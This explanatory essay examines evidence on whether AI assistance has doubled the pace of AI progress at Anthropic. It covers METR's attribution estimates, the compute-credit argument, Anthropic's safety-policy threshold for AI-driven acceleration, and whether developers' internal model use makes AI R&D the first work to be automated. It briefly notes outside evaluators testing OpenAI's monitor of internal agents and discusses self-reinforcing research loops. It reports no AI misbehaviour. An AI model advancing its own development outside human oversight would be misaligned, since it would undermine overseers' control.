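In interviews, one researcher recalled that coding a single idea could once take two days, so some experiments were never run. The researcher said AI had let people test far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI.

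Hiring can explain an acceleration in model improvement only if hiring itself sped up. Anthropic's staff was also growing between March 2024 and October 2025, so the earlier pace of improvement already reflects ordinary staff growth. METR had the headcount data and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but it could not publish its full reasoning.

In April, Anthropic wrote in Mythos Preview's system card that the gains it could identify came from human research, not AI assistance. Mythos Preview accounts for much of the early rise in AECI, so this statement seems to contradict the idea that AI caused the acceleration.

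The difference in dates resolves most of the contradiction. Staff were already using Mythos Preview in March 2026, so the research that led to it must have happened earlier, with help from weaker models. This fits METR's view that other factors mattered a lot in late 2025. METR's 80% estimate is for October 2026, when staff had been working with Mythos Preview and its successors for months.

The statement itself has problems too. A company can trace a major new method to the person who thought of it much more easily than it can trace a thousand small contributions, such as a bug that an agent fixed overnight or a failed run that the agent stopped early. The gains Anthropic could identify may therefore have been the ones most likely to come from people. Human research is also hard to separate from AI assistance. If a researcher has ten ideas, an agent codes all ten, and the seventh works,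 the idea was human, but without the agent the researcher might have stopped after the third.

Anthropic also had an interest in the answer, because in April it was arguing that AI had not yet dramatically accelerated its progress, and crediting people with the gains supported that argument.

METR's account also has a weakness. It implies that human research and other factors raised the pace in late 2025, that their effect then shrank, and that AI made up the difference, so the total stayed near 2x. This could have happened, since developers soon use up the gain from a new method or a larger model, and AI's contribution was growing throughout. But whatever raised the pace in 2025 may still be raising it, and AI's share may be well below 80%. Cotra points out that Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for preferring the first explanation.

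### Whether computing power deserves part of the credit

Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration METR estimated should be credited to AI, but not the estimate itself. If Anthropic gave its faster researchers more chips, as Tadepalli expects, some of the acceleration that METR credits to AI came from the extra compute for experiments.

According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula and assumes that extra compute costs the same per chip however much a company uses. Under these assumptions, the company should increase compute by the same factor as labour. If AI makes researchers 4 times as productive and Anthropic also gives them 4 times the chips, software progress becomes 4 times as fast. The increase in labour multiplies the speed by about 2.1 (4^0.55), and the extra chips multiply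 it by about 1.9 (4^0.45).

Tadepalli divides the credit in proportion to the exponents, giving AI 55% of METR's 80% and compute 45%. AI's share of the whole acceleration falls to 44%, compute's share is 36%, and the other 20% remains unexplained.

METR's statement that training compute did not cause the acceleration doesn't rule out experiment compute as a cause. A company could keep its final training runs on the old trend and still triple the number of chips it uses for experiments. METR also said it saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months, which Tadepalli takes to mean that Anthropic can add more. But one researcher METR interviewed described being "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", as one would expect at a company where code has become easy to produce and chips have become more valuable.

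The weakest assumption is that the price of compute stays constant. Anthropic has to buy the extra chips or take them from model training and customers, and the cost presumably rises as it takes more. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5 times with each doubling. That increase is steep, but not absurd when chips are scarce and customers want the same machines. By Greenblatt's formula, a company facing such prices would use only about 1.5 times as much experiment compute in response to a 4x labour uplift.

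Anthropic might also have been slow to reallocate its chips. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe, since AI companies constantly revisit how they allocate compute. For AI's share to reach 80%, Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the optimal adjustment in the first year of the acceleration.

A more basic reply is that the answer depends on what "due to AI" means. If AI had never sped up the researchers, they would not have needed the extra chips and Anthropic would not have supplied them. Both the 44% and the 36% would then disappear, so in this sense METR's 80% can stand. Tadepalli's split instead estimates how much of the acceleration would remain if the researchers kept their agents but had no extra chips. This estimate is more useful to a government considering limits on research compute, and Tadepalli argues that the result favours such limits.

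This reply works only for chips that Anthropic added because its researchers had become faster, but Anthropic also had another reason to add chips. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three to four times for OpenAI, and that more revenue means more money for compute. A company growing at that rate would have bought many more chips even if its staff had never used Claude. On either definition, the progress from those chips would not be due to AI's work in research.

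Nobody outside Anthropic can say how large this effect was. Tadepalli has no measurement of the growth in experiment compute and infers it from what a sensible company would do. Anthropic has proposed that AI developers regularly publish how they allocate their compute, and figures that separated experiments from final training runs would test the argument directly. Without such figures, AI's share could plausibly range from under half to METR's 80%. The upper end is easier to defend if one counts the chips that AI's help made worth buying.

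### The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy

The size and cause of the acceleration also matter under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the company sets out which levels of AI capability call for stronger precautions. One threshold is for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises the version in force since July 2026, two conditions have to hold:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI R&D.
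2. The doubling is plausibly attributable to AI automating AI R&D, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

METR's 2x may not meet the first condition, because METR used a different baseline. Suppose AECI rose by an average of 10 points a year between March 2024 and October 2025, its fastest sustained rate before AI helped much was 12, and it now rises by 20. The pace has doubled by METR's measure but is only 1.67 times the policy's baseline. The policy's baseline could also be lower than METR's, because Anthropic's staff were using Claude Code for part of METR's baseline period and progress without AI may have been slower.

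The word "plausibly" makes the second condition easy to meet. An AI share of 80% surely meets it, but a share of 44% might not, because the policy contrasts AI with compute and Tadepalli argues that the two grew together.

Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. This was a personal opinion, and Cotra had not seen the redacted evidence, but METR's official view is close. Alongside the assessment, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about the August report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. But METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then, a month before Anthropic told the public that the speedup had not reached a factor of 2.

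METR (2026) had warned of this kind of case in its review of the February risk report, objecting that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI fully automates R&D. By METR's account, the models of autumn 2026 still could not make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training, yet the pace had roughly doubled.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in the S-1 for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended version on November 10, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

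The policy allows this, since Anthropic only has to expect a doubling. The wording also let the company accept that it had reached the threshold without agreeing that it had crossed it in July, or that its August report had been too low. Anthropic had reasons both to report faster progress and to play it down. Investors can sue over risks that a prospectus leaves out, which favours an early admission, and faster progress makes the company look more valuable. But as Chan and Huamani point out, Amodei had called in September for the industry to slow down, and it was awkward for his own company to be speeding up. The statement is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic expects AI to double its pace, but only weak evidence about whether this has already happened.

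### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and the evidence from Anthropic's two main competitors is not comparable. OpenAI's September 2026 account of its research organisation reports how long its agents run, how often they succeed and how many experiments its researchers start. Google DeepMind's best figure is AlphaEvolve's 1% reduction in Gemini's training time. These figures measure parts of the process, but they don't show how much faster either company's models improve or how much of any change is due to AI.

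Outside evaluators have also worked inside OpenAI, but not to study whether AI makes its models improve faster. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks there testing the system that monitors the company's internal agents.

Public benchmark scores give some indirect evidence. METR got a lower figure, 1.4x, when it included all developers' models. This could mean that the industry has sped up less than Anthropic, although METR's own explanations for the lower figure concern flaws in the comparison. Epoch AI looked for acceleration across the field by fitting several curves to four measures of capability and checking which best predicted data it had held back. Three of the four measures, including Epoch AI's own index and METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration.

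Epoch AI found that the acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. The first reasoning models appeared in 2024, when AI could do very little research, so this acceleration came mainly from a new training method that people had developed. If models from OpenAI or Google DeepMind began improving twice as fast, the reason could be similar, and a benchmark trend alone would not reveal the cause.

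Benchmarks are also becoming less useful for the comparison. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's review of its tests of public models, conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. Tests of public models also leave out unreleased ones, and at Anthropic it was the unreleased models that made a lasting change in pace look more likely than a single jump.

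## Whether the loop favours the tasks AI developers themselves perform

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it may not have changed the order in which models learn different kinds of work. METR estimated the acceleration for well-specified tasks, which accountants and chemists also have plenty of. Faster progress alone therefore doesn't show that AI developers will automate their own jobs before other people's.

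### The argument, step by step

People who expect AI R&D to go first rarely write out every step. In full, the argument is roughly this:

1. Staff at an AI developer notice models' failures first on their own tasks, many of which are AI R&D.
2. They can recognise these failures and fix them, either in the tool or in the training of the next model.
3. The fixes help models more with AI R&D than with other work.
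4. Models that are better at AI R&D supply more research labour, so the next model arrives sooner and another round of fixes begins.
5. Models therefore master AI R&D before they master most other work.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which more capable models add research labour and that labour produces still more capable models. *Four views of AI automation* points out that this is a loop only for the company as a whole. A researcher who works faster with AI doesn't speed up further until the next model arrives.

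Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that models can already automate coding, a major component of AI R&D. Clark cites Mythos Preview's 93.9% score on SWE-bench, which is weak evidence about other parts of research.

More research labour can make AI models' improvement at AI R&D pull further ahead of their improvement at other work, but it can't by itself create that lead. Suppose each new model is 20% better than the last at AI R&D and 10% better at everything else, and a developer makes two models a year. After a year, its models are 44% better at AI R&D and 21% better at other work. If AI helps the developer make four models a year instead, the gains are 107% and 46%. But if each model were 10% better at everything, AI R&D would have no lead however many models the developer made.

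The order therefore depends on what developers improve in each round. They may improve AI R&D skills because staff complain about the failures they see, or because management has decided to. The best-known forecast, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, relies mainly on a management decision. In it, a fictional company deliberately builds agents that are good at AI research. The company's large codebase and the ease of checking code help it succeed.

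Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* explains that AI companies have a motive to automate their own research because the first to do so could gain a decisive advantage. *The Runaway AI Train*, a post on a little-known blog, says that AI research has no physical bottlenecks because it happens on computers, although waiting for chips may be one.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If its models become better at AI R&D than at other work, that would be partly because the company aimed for it, whether or not complaints from its staff also helped.

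If developers' internal use of models also affects which tasks models get good at first, models should do better at software and machine learning than at other work that takes people the same amount of time. This lead should have grown since 2025, when staff began to use agents heavily. Within AI R&D, models should be best at the tasks staff do every day.

### How far ahead software is

METR's time horizon makes it possible to compare different kinds of work on one scale. The METR paper that introduced it, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), used the time a skilled person needs for a task as the measure of its difficulty. The researchers fitted a curve to each model's results and found the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In simplified form,

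chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% reliability horizon was about a fifth of the 50% horizon. By this formula, a model with a one-hour 50% horizon would succeed at 80% of 12-minute tasks and about 36% of two-hour tasks.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to benchmarks from other fields. In software, contest mathematics and science questions, models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. In visual computer use, where a model navigates screens and web pages, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. In self-driving, horizons doubled only every 20 months.

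A gap of 40 to 100 times is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If the horizons for software and computer use both doubled every four months, computer use would trail software by about two years. Driving would fall further behind each year.

Errors in the human times probably can't explain such a large gap. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error could make METR's horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Even if two fields had errors of this size in opposite directions, together they would account for about a fivefold gap. However, METR warns that its data for many of the other benchmarks are less robust.

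The gap in ability may also be smaller than the gap in time horizons implies. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that software tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. If the same is true of computer use, models could close much of the gap quickly.

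Models' lead in software over computer use and driving fits the argument that the loop favours developers' own tasks, but other results don't. Models were as good at contest mathematics as at software, though few engineers solve contest problems at work. They were poor at using browsers, which AI developers' staff do all day. The lead over computer use also wasn't growing. These figures are from July 2025, before most of the heavy internal use, so they don't capture its later effects.

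More recent data cover software much better than other fields. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish now doubles every 3.6 months. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most of the tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so faster growth on them doesn't show that models are improving faster at software than at law or accounting.

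Researchers sometimes call models' unusual strength at such tasks a capability spike, and it has proved hard to explain from METR's tasks alone. One analyst had GPT-5.4 grade the tasks on about 25 features, including how easily an agent can check its own work and how closely the task resembles common training material. The analyst then looked at where four models did better or worse than task length would predict, and found that hardly any feature made a measurable difference. This is weak evidence against explaining the spike by easy checking or familiar training material, because every task in the suite is an automatically graded software task, and the features may not vary enough to show an effect.

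The acceleration that Epoch AI linked to reasoning models provides some evidence from outside METR's suite. These models' scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models, and developers had begun to use much more reinforcement learning at around the same time. The only measure that showed no acceleration was based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. If developers' internal use of their models were the main cause, one would expect to see the acceleration in machine learning. But a single benchmark could easily miss the effect, especially if its problems are unlike those that staff work on.

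### Weak spots within AI R&D

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues also tested models on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, describes two of the tasks. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

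The result on evaluation design is a problem for the argument. AI developers test every model they make, so their staff design evaluations regularly, notice when a model's suggestions are bad, and know how to improve them. If internal use were enough, models should be good at designing evaluations by now.

Models do seem to be improving at these tasks. METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. That rating is hard to reconcile with METR's staff finding none of the designs useful, unless a design can meet a minimum standard without being worth adopting. The improvement is consistent with a feedback route that works slowly when people have to judge each attempt, but also with general progress.

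OpenAI's own figures also show large differences within AI R&D. From August to mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs. The rate was only 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. OpenAI's staff do both kinds of work, so their use of the models can't explain the difference, though they may do one kind much more often.

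Not all coding is easy for models. Model-serving software, for example, has to run fast on many machines at once, and an agent can't confirm that with a quick test. The monitoring figure may also overstate the agents' ability, since an agent watching a healthy run may only have to report that nothing is wrong.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If the October rates apply to tasks in the middle of each range, the time-horizon formula gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, far below the work week that METR's tasks suggest.

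Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80% reliability. Naam extrapolates from benchmark scores that the best models of early September should have had a time horizon of 26.7 hours, but calculates horizons of 12 minutes on OpenAI's own research tasks and 9 minutes on Google's. The extrapolated horizon is 133 times the OpenAI figure and 177 times the Google figure. When the comparison uses the same models on both sides, the ratios are 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

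Some of the gap comes from how the companies collect the data. A benchmark task has full instructions and a known solution, whereas a researcher may leave out an important fact or ask for something impossible. OpenAI also counts a task as a failure if somebody had to help. METR found as early as 2025 that models did much worse on "messier" tasks.

Naam uses these ratios to argue that forecasts of very rapid progress are wrong, but they are also relevant to which work is automated first. If models learned mainly from staff's failures, one would expect them to be unusually good at staff's real tasks, but they are much worse at those than at benchmark tasks from the same field. A high score on a software benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how much of AI R&D the models have mastered. The loop could still favour developers' own tasks, because models may do even worse at equally messy work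 in law or accounting.

### Research mathematics

Mathematics is a useful test because most of an AI developer's staff don't do mathematical research. If internal use determined which skills models gained first, they should have become good at mathematics later than at AI R&D.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a collection of new mathematical results from an internal model. Many came with formal proofs, which a computer program can check step by step. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 others. Despite these results, OpenAI's agents were failing that month at about half of the two-to-four-hour jobs its researchers gave them.

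Reinforcement learning is a simpler explanation for the success in mathematics. A program can check a model's proofs thousands of times an hour, but it can't check the model's choice of research directions that quickly.

The tasks described so far fall into four groups:

| | A program can check most of the answer | People have to judge the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Common work at an AI developer | Speeding up training code: models do very well | Designing evaluations: models do poorly but are improving |
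| Rare work at an AI developer | Proving theorems: models do very well | Scoring philosophical arguments: models do worse than people |

Models' performance differs much more between the columns than between the rows, which suggests that checkable answers matter more than whether staff do the work themselves. But four examples can't settle the matter, and automatic checks are not enough by themselves. Models were far behind on the main computer-use benchmarks in 2025, even though scripts can check those results too.

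A defender of the argument could point out that somebody at OpenAI probably used the internal model for mathematics, noticed its mistakes and helped to fix them. But then the order in which tasks are automated would depend on which projects a company takes on, and a company could put mathematics, chemistry or law first by hiring a team for it. This is much weaker than the claim that AI developers will automate their own jobs first.

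Mathematics also overlaps with coding. A formal proof is a kind of program, so practice at one may help with the other. Even if models can excel at a task that developers rarely use them for internally, internal use may still improve their coding. Staff can report failures from real work, and developers can turn those with checkable solutions into reinforcement learning tasks.

### Other reasons for a lead in coding

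Developers would have strong reasons to improve their models' coding even if none of their staff used the models. Customers supply a lot of feedback on coding, and Cursor now learns mostly from its outside users. Coding revenue also pays for more chips and training, and gives managers a reason to put coding first when they decide what the next model should learn.

Programmers have also published an enormous amount of code with its tests and bug reports, which anyone can turn into training tasks. Transformer mentions Mechanize, a start-up that builds training data meant to fully automate software engineering. A developer can buy such data without asking its own engineers what went wrong. There is no comparable public collection of, say, audited accounts with every mistake labelled and corrected.

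Code is also relatively easy for a language model to work with. It is text, it runs within seconds, and a failed attempt is easy to retry, whereas a robot that drops a box has to pick it up before trying again.

These causes are hard to separate because they reinforce each other. A company with good coding models gets more customers, who provide feedback and money, while its staff use the models more and find more failures. Davidson also attributes part of the recent speedup to reinforcement learning, arguing that it let the same research effort produce more progress. Some of the apparent loop may therefore be the effect of one very productive method on the fields that suit it.

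A separate effect of internal use should be easiest to see in work that customers hardly ever do, such as monitoring the training of a frontier model. Customers' feedback on that task can't explain much of OpenAI's 79% success rate at it. This is one of the few figures that support an effect of internal use in particular, but general skill at reading logs and error messages could also produce it.

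### Whether the gains reach other work

A lead in AI R&D matters less if other fields catch up within months. This could happen if models apply the same skills elsewhere, or if automated researchers develop better ways to train models for those fields.

Some coding skills carry over to other work. Reading long files, using tools and checking intermediate results are useful in many office jobs, which helps explain why OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters could adopt a coding agent. The 2025 horizons also suggest that general progress helps several fields at once, since models improved at computer use about as fast as they did at software tasks. But they remained far behind at computer use, so skill at coding evidently didn't make them equally good at finding a button on a screen.

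If automated researchers found a way for models to learn a profession from a few hundred examples, nearly every field would benefit soon after AI R&D did. If each field instead needs its own practice tasks and expert graders, models could build the software for training a model in accounting, but accountants would still need to decide which answers are right. The results so far make the transfer to other sciences described in *When AI builds itself* more plausible in fields where work can be checked quickly and cheaply than in those where an experiment takes a year.

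*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that the order will be the opposite, because research depends on taste, ideas and a great deal of work that fits no category, and nobody really knows how to train models for these things. METR's results on evaluation design support this, as do OpenAI's researchers, who still criticise their agents' research judgement and complain of "AI slop".

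The essay's title overstates the case, because much other work also depends on judgement that nobody can score, and some of it is physical. But the essay could be right about jobs that consist mostly of routine work with clear answers. AI might take over such a job completely while people at AI developers are still deciding which experiments to run.

AI models may not lack research judgement for long. Asked about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's researchers credited people, but they said Codex helped generate key pretraining insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last. These accounts come from OpenAI's interviews with its own staff, and Codex's contribution to the insights could have been large or small.

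Growing use by legal and finance staff could also widen the loop, since they will notice failures that engineers never see, but they are less able to act on them. An engineer can turn a crashed job into a practice task with an automatic check, whereas a lawyer who spots a badly drafted contract clause may have to explain the problem to an engineer. The clause may also do no harm until a dispute years later. There is no public example of a lawyer's complaint that became a training task. OpenAI also reports that agent use is growing faster among its researchers than in other teams, so its internal feedback may be shifting further towards research.

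### Comparing developers

Isolating the effect of internal use would require comparing two developers with similar revenue, code data and training budgets, one whose staff use their own model all day and one whose staff use a competitor's. Meta may have partly resembled the second developer in spring 2026, when some of its staff appear to have used Claude.

An outside evaluator could then give both developers' models two sets of tasks. One set would come from the daily work of training models. The other would come from software work that AI developers rarely do, such as repairing a bank's payment system, and would match the first in human working time and in how easily a program can check the answers. The estimate would be

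effect of internal use = (A's R&D score − A's other score) − (B's R&D score − B's other score)

If company A's model scored 60% on the R&D tasks and 50% on the others, and company B's scored 48% and 45%, the gaps would be 10 and 3 percentage points, and the effect would be the difference, 7 points. Revenue, public code and reinforcement learning should raise both of a company's scores, so comparing the gaps removes much of their influence. A deliberate decision to train for AI R&D could still widen A's gap. To account for that, the evaluator would also need to know whether A improved most on the failures its staff had reported.

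Public data are not enough to compare how much AI developers gain from using their own models. Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's tasks, but Anthropic, whose staff probably rely on their own models as heavily as anyone, has released less detail. The figures of 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google also come from different tasks, so they can't show which company gains more.
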